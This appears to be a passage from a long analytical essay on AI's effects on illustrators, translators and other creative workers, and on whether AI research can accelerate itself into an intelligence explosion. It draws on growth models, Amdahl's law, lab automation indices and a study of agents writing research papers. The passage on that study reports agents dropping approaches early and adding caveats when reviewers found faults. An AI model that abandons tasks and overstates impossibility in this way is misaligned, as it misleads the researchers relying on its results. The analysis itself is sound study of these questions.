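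Sun's remaining explanation is that good writing needs experience of the world. Her own non-fiction requires interviewing people and seeing places for herself. Better rubrics and a bigger budget would not give a model those experiences, although an agent might interview people by email or telephone. Fiction depends less directly on fresh reporting, since a novelist can work from memory and reading, and a model has read far more than any novelist.

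## Does human creative work keep its market value?

A machine that draws better than illustrators will not necessarily put them out of work, because its owner may earn more by using it for something else. But illustrators can lose their living to a worse one if it is cheap enough. The market value of human work therefore depends on the price of the machine's time as well as the quality of its pictures.

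### Comparative advantage

If a person and a machine can both draw illustrations and prepare accounts, the one that draws more illustrations in an hour has an absolute advantage in illustration, while the one that gives up less accounting work for each illustration has a comparative advantage in it.

| | Illustrations per hour | Sets of accounts per hour | Accounts given up for each illustration |
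|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine | 4 | 20 | 5 |

The machine has an absolute advantage in both accounting and illustration, but the person has a comparative advantage in illustration. If there are few machines and customers pay $30 for a set of accounts, a machine earns $600 an hour from accounting. Its owner would have to charge $150 per illustration to earn as much from drawing. A person can charge slightly less and keep the work, earning almost five times what they would earn from accounting.

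This changes when machines become plentiful. If anyone can rent one for $40 an hour, it produces an illustration for $10, and a person can't charge more. In general, if a machine-hour costs $c$, and the person and the machine draw $a_H$ and $a_M$ illustrations an hour, the person's hourly wage $w$ has a ceiling:

$$w \le \frac{a_H}{a_M}\, c$$

If a machine-hour costs $4, a person can earn at most $1 an hour from illustration. The person still has a comparative advantage in illustration, since an hour of accounting would bring in only 20 cents. Comparative advantage determines which work people do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

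Cheap machines also make other things cheaper. At $40 per machine-hour, the illustrator's $10 buys five sets of accounts, just as $150 did before. But machines don't make land, so her rent may not fall with her wage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* therefore argues that comparative advantage leaves people with good jobs only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as scarce computing or restrictions on data centres' use of land and energy. *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that no economic law guarantees enough jobs or any minimum level of pay; people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

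Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing expands, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce the work, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. That share can shrink without wages falling if output grows fast enough.

The example so far assumes that customers don't care who drew the picture. If they will pay a premium $m$ for a human illustration, the ceiling becomes

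$$w \le a_H\left(\frac{c}{a_M} + m\right)$$

If a machine-hour costs $40 and buyers pay a $30 premium for human work, a person can earn $40 an hour. As machine-hours get cheaper, the premium becomes almost the whole wage. So the claim that people will keep wanting work by other people matters most when machines are both good and cheap.

### Freelance work before and after the generators

Freelance platforms show the effects of new technology early. Clients on a platform such as Upwork hire for one short job at a time, whereas ordinary employment contracts cover many tasks and adjust slowly, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains.

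Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork freelancers around the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in spring 2022 and of ChatGPT that November. Freelancers in highly affected occupations got fewer jobs and earned less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that for writing-related services, monthly jobs fell 2% and monthly earnings fell 5% after ChatGPT's release, which implies roughly 3% less pay per job.

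*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a much larger effect from a 2025 study by Demirci and colleagues. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Both studies can be right because they measure different things. When there is less work and some freelancers leave, the total number of jobs falls faster than the number each remaining freelancer gets.

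Such studies usually rely on a difference-in-differences calculation:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{affected}_{\text{after}} - \text{affected}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{comparison}_{\text{after}} - \text{comparison}_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the change in the comparison group removes the effect of anything that cut hiring in both groups by the same proportion. During 2022, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 4%, while the pandemic boom in remote hiring was fading. If the firms that cut back in response were mainly buying text and code, the calculation would wrongly attribute part of the loss to ChatGPT.

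An Upwork study summarised in *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) found that clients posted fewer text and coding jobs after ChatGPT's release, but found no such effect for image work. This is what we would expect if ChatGPT caused the fall, since it could not make pictures at the time. A general drop in demand for remote work would probably have reduced image jobs too.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In work that complements AI, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. In the exposed occupations, however, experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), and there are signs that they were hit hardest. Frey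 and Osborne had expected stars to be safer, but a five-star rating on Upwork doesn't make a freelancer a star in the way that a novelist with a loyal readership is.

### Four markets for pictures

The spread of image generators in late 2022 let researchers compare affected artists with less affected ones. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) covers 197,068 orders on a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) covers Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, and *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) covers the art site DeviantArt. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses data from a large marketplace for stock images.

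| Market | Affected group | Comparison group | Start | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commissions | Anime characters | Wallpaper | October 2022 | Prices −64%, orders +121%, revenue +56% |
| Pixiv | Illustrators not using AI | Comic artists | October 2022 | Uploads −10.1% |
| DeviantArt | Digital artists not using AI | Craft artists | November 2022 | Works published −21% |
| Stock images | Markets that allowed AI | Markets that barred it | December 2022 | Sales +39%, non-AI artists −23% |

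The Chinese study has an unusually clear starting point. On 6 October 2022, hackers leaked the model behind NovelAI, a service that had begun selling anime-style pictures three days earlier. Chinese artists and customers, who had had little access to image generators, could suddenly run one for almost nothing. The model produced only anime-style images, so wallpaper commissions could serve as a comparison.

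Its three estimates can't all be ordinary percentages. If prices fell by 64% and orders rose by 121%, revenue would fall to 80% of its old level (0.36 × 2.21), not show the reported rise of 57%. The estimates are consistent as differences in natural logarithms, which can be added (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). If that is what they are, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

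Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so newcomers did not replace them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these artists benefited, but they earned about half as much per order on the corrected figures, so their hourly pay rose only if they finished each order in about half the time or less. The growth came from cheap personal orders, while prices, orders and revenue for commercial work stayed fairly stable. The data stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak.

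By November 2022, AI had made about 22% of new illustrations on the art-sharing site Pixiv but only 4% of comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. Illustrators who did not use AI uploaded less, and those who sold work through links on their pages cut their uploads by 14.3%, more than the average. Kim and colleagues also found that each illustration attracted fewer bookmarks, and that uploads fell most among artists who drew the characters most popular with AI users, from franchises such as *Pokémon*. The illustrators most exposed to AI began drawing characters from more franchises and avoided the subject tags that AI users favoured.

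These patterns point to competition for attention, although uploads and bookmarks don't measure income. The DeviantArt result is harder to interpret because, when the site introduced its image generator, it also began adding members' pictures to training data by default. Some artists may have stopped posting to keep their work out of the training data, even if they had lost no customers.

The tools of 2022 and 2023 affected all four markets, and current generators are much better. The estimates are good evidence that cheap machine-made images can displace human ones, but they are not a reliable measure of how large the effect is now.

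### How translators' work changed

Translators have faced machine competition for longer than illustrators have. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010. Where people used Google Translate more, translator employment fell relative to other places, and placebo tests supported the link. The translation industry's revenue grew by about 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to an article on the study published by Convoco. US consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so the industry shrank in real terms unless the figures are already adjusted for inflation.

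Language models have added to the pressure on translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Neither trend has a comparison group, but both agree with the study of local markets.

Many translators who still have work are now paid less to correct text that agencies have translated by machine, a job the trade calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. At the old rate, a translator who took 12 minutes to translate each minute of video would have earned $25 an hour. To earn the same from post-editing, the translator would have to finish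 each minute of video in 3.6 minutes.

Checking a machine translation carefully may not be fast. Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English, finds it two or three times harder than translating, because he has to question both texts at once. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse this work, known as post-editing, and less skilled people are taking their places. Some companies have begun to skip the human check.

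A European association surveyed 1,785 literary translators in January 2026, as Solym (2026) reports in *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer*. About 30% blamed AI for fewer orders, lost prospects or a move to worse-paid work. Clients had offered post-editing, which means correcting machine translations, to 32.5%, and two-thirds of those had refused it. The translators chose whether to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

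Some illustrators have also kept a job but lost the task they trained for. The Straits Times' *Hired to draw, told to prompt* describes a Malaysian graduate who joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator but ended up writing instructions for an image generator. Her case would not count as a job loss in employment statistics.

### Surveys and employment figures

Artists report far worse effects than national statistics show. In a 2026 survey of 549 British illustrators, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose AI, and more than half reported lower income (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). In Japan, only about 12% of creative professionals said AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7% had lost more than half of it (The Decoder, *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative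 AI*). The surveys asked different questions, and an illustrator who lost a single commission would count toward the British 46%.

PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey answered by 600 British photographers, about a fifth of their association's members. Most said they had lost work, yet the respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. The reported losses are also hard to reconcile, since £34,900 per person and £1,012 million in total would imply about 29,000 photographers, while the association has about 3,000 members.

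Politano reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including over 100,000 in film and television, nearly a third of that sector. All the digital arts lost jobs while in-person entertainment grew, which he considers perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. But he also names consolidation in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences turning to social media as causes. These would also hurt digital work more than live shows, so the contrast can't separate their effects from AI's.

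*Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) found much less damage in US artistic occupations. It compared occupations more and less exposed to language models, before and after late 2022. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall, and in some calculations they rose slightly. The results for employment were ambiguous, and working hours changed more than pay. According to Semafor's *AI is not replacing artists but is changing how they work*, even the artists most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022.

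This is useful evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay, at least in the early years. However, an index of what language models can do may miss an illustrator's exposure to image generators, and average earnings among working artists exclude people who have left the profession. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose between two dates six months apart. Adobe sells AI tools to those professionals, and six months is too short to establish a trend.

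### What people say and what they buy

Experiments on labels test the demand claim directly because they change only what people believe about a work. Chen and colleagues review many of them. People liked the same paintings less when they were labelled as AI-made, and rated them lower for beauty, profundity and worth. Studies of music found a similar effect. Some people marked down the AI-labelled works even though they said they couldn't tell AI work from human work. In another experiment, people lowered their rating of an image after learning that AI had made it.

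In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But people often overstate what they would spend when they don't actually have to pay.

Sales on the stock-image marketplace are better evidence, because customers spent real money. Waikar (2025) explains in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that, from December 2022, the marketplace required sellers to label AI images. Total sales rose by 39%, but purchases of images made without AI fell, so customers evidently treated labelled AI images as substitutes for human ones. Some artists left, and they were probably weaker on average than those who stayed, since the quality of the remaining human images improved.

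The demand claim therefore looks wrong for stock pictures. A business choosing an image for a pamphlet wants one that suits the page, and the pamphlet's readers will never see the marketplace's label. Someone choosing a painting for her own wall may care much more about who painted it, but neither the surveys nor the stock-image sales show how much she would pay for that.

### Missing and false labels

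When a work has no label, people guess whether a human or a machine made it. In the Astral Codex Ten picture test, readers were more likely to attribute a picture to a human if it was their favourite. A machine-made picture that people like can therefore receive the premium for human work even if nobody lies about who made it.

Missing labels can also lower the price of human work. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a human illustration and $20 for a machine's, but can't tell which is which. If half the pictures on sale are machine-made, she will pay only $60 for one, and illustrators who need $70 to cover their time will leave the market. If machines then make three-quarters of the pictures, the price she will pay falls to $40 and more illustrators leave, even though she would still pay $100 for a picture she knew was human-made.

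A false label does the same damage. The label experiments show that the premium depends on who people believe made a picture, so a seller who passes off machine work as his own can collect it. Disclosure rules therefore need a way to catch people who ignore them. Pixiv relies mainly on artists to declare AI use but also runs its own detection software. None of the self-published novels in the Amazon study came with an AI disclosure, and a rule requiring one can't be enforced with a detector that misses nearly all prose from fine-tuned models.

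Artists can also label their own work as human. *Struggle Premium* cites research by Bellaiche and colleagues suggesting that people rate art higher when they think a human made it, rather than lower when they think a machine did. If so, a trusted human-made label could help artists even where the law doesn't require people to disclose their use of AI. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books, but it relies largely on authors' word. Drafts and recordings of work in progress might persuade buyers more. Another study cited in *Struggle Premium* found that drawing attention to human labour increased a work's perceived authenticity more than visible imperfections did.

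Live performers have less need for a label saying their work is human-made, because the audience can see who is playing. Politano describes how file-sharing and then streaming cut the price of recorded music. Recordings increasingly became advertisements for concerts and merchandise, which brought in a growing share of musicians' income. Musicians who can fill a hall may be able to rely on that income again if machine-made songs reduce the value of recordings further. This option offers much less to a session player who records background music, or to an illustrator whose customers see only the finished picture.

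## Does an intelligence explosion need machines that are good at everything?

Good's feedback loop uses only one of his ultraintelligent machine's abilities, designing machines. A machine that had this skill but was poor at law and fiction could start an intelligence explosion if improving AI mostly means inventing and coding better training methods. But if the work also takes experiments, chips, data and the labour of many professions, skill at AI research alone will soon not be enough.

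### A narrow route and a broad one

On the narrow route, a developer with a fixed stock of chips uses AI systems as researchers to find more efficient algorithms. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which find further improvements. Broader abilities come later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to go on learning while in use. Either discovery would help most in fields where training material is scarce or expensive.

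On the broad route, machines do many kinds of work throughout the economy, including making chips and building power stations. The extra output pays for more computing and data, which make the machines better. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, and call the result a "general automation explosion". According to the notes to the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil considers an intelligence explosion implausible but expects an economy that doubles every year or two. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so he has a commercial interest in the broad route.

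Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad capabilities separately. In their equations, only the narrow ones, those useful for improving algorithms, determine whether algorithmic progress speeds itself up. AI research could therefore accelerate without machines being good at other work, and the acceleration might not make them better at it. Machines could improve quickly at mathematics and programming while hardly improving in fields with too little data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

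### When does growth accelerate?

Let $C$ be the capability of AI systems and $R$ the effort that goes into AI research. A common model, based on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, gives the growth rate of capability as

$$\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = R^{\lambda}\, C^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If a fixed number of people supply the effort, growth slows as $C$ rises.

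If AI supplies the effort, so that $R$ rises in proportion to $C$, we can choose units in which $R = C$, and the growth rate becomes $C^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of capability then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The table assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
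|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold, so progress is enormous even in the slowest column. In the fastest column, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Physical limits would make the model stop applying long before then.

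A $\lambda$ above 1 is unlikely, since researchers often duplicate one another's work. But the speed-up depends only on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so $\lambda = 0.6$ with $\beta = 0.4$ also makes each doubling take 0.87 times as long as the last.

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to capability matters more. It implies that a better model is equivalent to more researchers who can do every part of the job.

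### Bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of AI research a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. If a share $p$ of the work speeds up by a factor $s$, the whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s} = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.008} \approx 4.8$$

This is Amdahl's law, from computer design. Making the 80% infinitely fast would only raise the factor to 5, because the remaining 20% of the work already takes 96% of the time. Extending the same hundredfold speed-up to 99% of the work would raise the factor to 50. So even on the narrow route, a system needs to be good at nearly everything an AI laboratory does.

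Anthropic has met this problem. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of lines Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)).

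Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In reality, a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers could think harder about each experiment and run fewer of them. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If research effort $R$ depends equally on thinking, $L$, and on computing for experiments, $E$, then

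$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, with a fixed amount of computing, even unlimited thinking could multiply research effort only about fivefold ($2^{7/3}$). They conclude that a software-only explosion would stop before it had improved efficiency tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, research effort has no upper limit. At 1, for example, a hundred times as much thinking gives ten times the research effort.

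Nobody knows the value for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to estimate it was inconclusive, and manufacturing is not a close comparison. Erdil and Barnett report that the computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on experiments. But both could have grown because companies were spending more on everything.

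Training a finished model also requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, and they illustrate an extreme case with the formula $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to a million leaves capability at 10,000 unless training compute also increases.

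### How broad is research?

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes a wide range of abilities. They list 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET and judge that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among these six. The other four include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time machines can do all of this, machines will have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

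This is a good argument about medicine, where researchers handle tissue samples, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. The argument applies better to the factories that make their chips. If the narrow route stalls for lack of computing power, AI can speed up the supply only by working in chipmaking, construction and energy, which requires broad abilities.

Erdil and Barnett also estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. These figures are a reason to expect most of AI's earnings to come from ordinary work. They don't rule out an explosion, because a small activity can determine the rate of growth if its output improves its own workers. Erdil and Barnett accept this possibility, and write that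 a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input.

So far, AI research looks like one of the earlier jobs to change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies, by contrast, report that agents now do much of their research. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about the order in which machines take over whole jobs, since people still direct this research.

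### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research work on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work had reached AL5.

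A rise this large in six months is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents and used its own models to rate them. The index also measures shares of work, not speed. By Amdahl's law, research would be 35% faster if the 26% were a share of working time and Claude cut that time to zero. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people need time to supervise it.

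OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also includes time that agents spend on dead ends.

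Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power to run them on.

Surveys of staff give higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that surveys like this rarely get well-calibrated answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that don't depend on anyone's impression. One is the share of AI research spending that goes on capital,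 which should rise if machines are replacing researchers.

### Two papers that their graders rejected

Outside evidence is scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model for tabular data has learned. The agents could not look up the answers, and researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

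Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

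The trouble began when a first idea failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, after weak tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the goal was impossible, a conclusion one author called "a huge leap". AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

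A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar faults. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that a runaway explosion is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and GPT-6 Astra came out later. Their results are therefore evidence about mid-2026 agents working alone, whereas laboratories pair agents with people who can tell them to start again.

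### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They replace the simple assumption that research effort rises in proportion to capability with two quantities to measure, so the condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- **Return to research, $\lambda/\beta$.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.
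- **Capability gained from better algorithms, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$.** When efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points.
- **Research effort gained from capability, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$.** This is the least certain quantity. To meet the condition, each extra index point must raise research effort by about 15%, since 1/6.5 is 0.15.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9% to their productivity, which is below the threshold.

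The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and using it halves the threshold. But if AI has less than doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, and speed is a fair measure of effort, each point has added at most about 4%.

| | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
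| Gain needed per index point | 15% | 7% |
| Staff estimate, 9% | Too low | High enough |
| Less than twice as fast, at most 4% | Too low | Too low |

Only the most optimistic combination meets the condition, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is very likely too high. They also assume that research effort has tripled each year. If the new agents have made it grow faster, the return to research is lower than they calculate. However, they expect the gain per point to be rising, because newer models help researchers more than early ones did.

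The pace of AI progress isn't enough to tell us whether that progress is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that a feedback loop can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. For example, a company that doubles its spending on chips will advance quickly whether or not its AI agents contribute anything.

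### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC-AGI test, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that general intelligence does not exist and that every mind is specialised for a particular body, environment and set of problems. He also argued that most of a person's ability comes from tools, books and other people, so improving one brain would soon bring little benefit. He added that no single person has designed a mind greater than their own, and that science already improves itself, because its results help scientists, yet advances at a roughly steady rate while using exponentially more resources.

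The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering have proved good at a huge range of unfamiliar things. His reply defends general ability, but the narrow route to an intelligence explosion hardly needs it, because a system specialised for AI research would fit Chollet's description of intelligence and could still improve AI. Chollet's point about lone minds is also weaker now that developers run thousands of agents with shared files and access to most of what people have published.

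Chollet's comparison with science is stronger. The usual reply is that discoveries don't create new scientists, who take more than twenty years to grow up and train, whereas a better AI model can start work as soon as there are chips to run it. AI research could therefore expand its own workforce much faster than human science can. But it would still need experiments, and if those limit progress, we should expect Chollet's steady rate.

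### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), asks why anyone should expect the growth of machine intelligence to accelerate for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. He thinks such a striking claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and hardware will run into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing has also often produced only linear gains in performance, such as a steady rise in the ratings of chess programs.

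On ideas, he draws on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the growth model, this means that $\beta$ is above zero, but an explosion requires only that $\lambda$ be larger. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so $\lambda$ is about five times $\beta$. Acceleration is therefore possible even if ideas get much harder to find. But for AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues' ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ is only about 1, which leaves little room for bottlenecks.

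The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither the linear nor the exponential description shows whether a better system speeds up research. That requires measuring how much more research each extra point makes possible, as Cunningham and colleagues try to do.

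Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Nobody has shown that the loop sustains itself, and even if it did for a year or two, the exponents could change. Cunningham and colleagues allow for temporary "growth spurts", in which AI improves the easy parts of an algorithm until the difficult parts limit further progress.

### Is choosing research problems a creative skill?

According to gentic.news, Anthropic says human researchers still have the advantage in choosing problems and recognising dead ends. These skills are close to the conceptual leaps that Frey and Osborne expected to stay human. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness. They could propose sensible ideas but could not reframe the question when those ideas failed. The researchers call this a lack of creative problem solving, although some of them blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get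 stuck on one approach.

Models are already getting better at some of this judgement. Anthropic compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the one the human researcher chose. Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding whether the project is worth doing.

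Good judgement is especially valuable when computing is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month and one in 50 works, giving it two improvements. If it could choose ideas well enough that one in ten worked, it would get ten improvements. Without better judgement, it would need five times as many chips to get the same result. AI researchers that are cheap to run can generate ideas in any quantity, so being able to reject most ideas before testing could matter more than being able to think of them.

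Nobody can write down a rule for choosing a good research problem or a good subject for a novel, but researchers get far better feedback on their choices than novelists, whose readers disagree with one another. A laboratory can often find out within days whether a training method works, at least on a small model, and can use the results to train the next system's judgement. Small tests sometimes mislead, though, and it may take months to learn whether the most important choices were right.

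A model could become an excellent judge of AI research without becoming a better novelist. But the two skills might share an ability, such as noticing that a draft is competent but pointless. If so, training the model on research decisions alone would also improve its stories.
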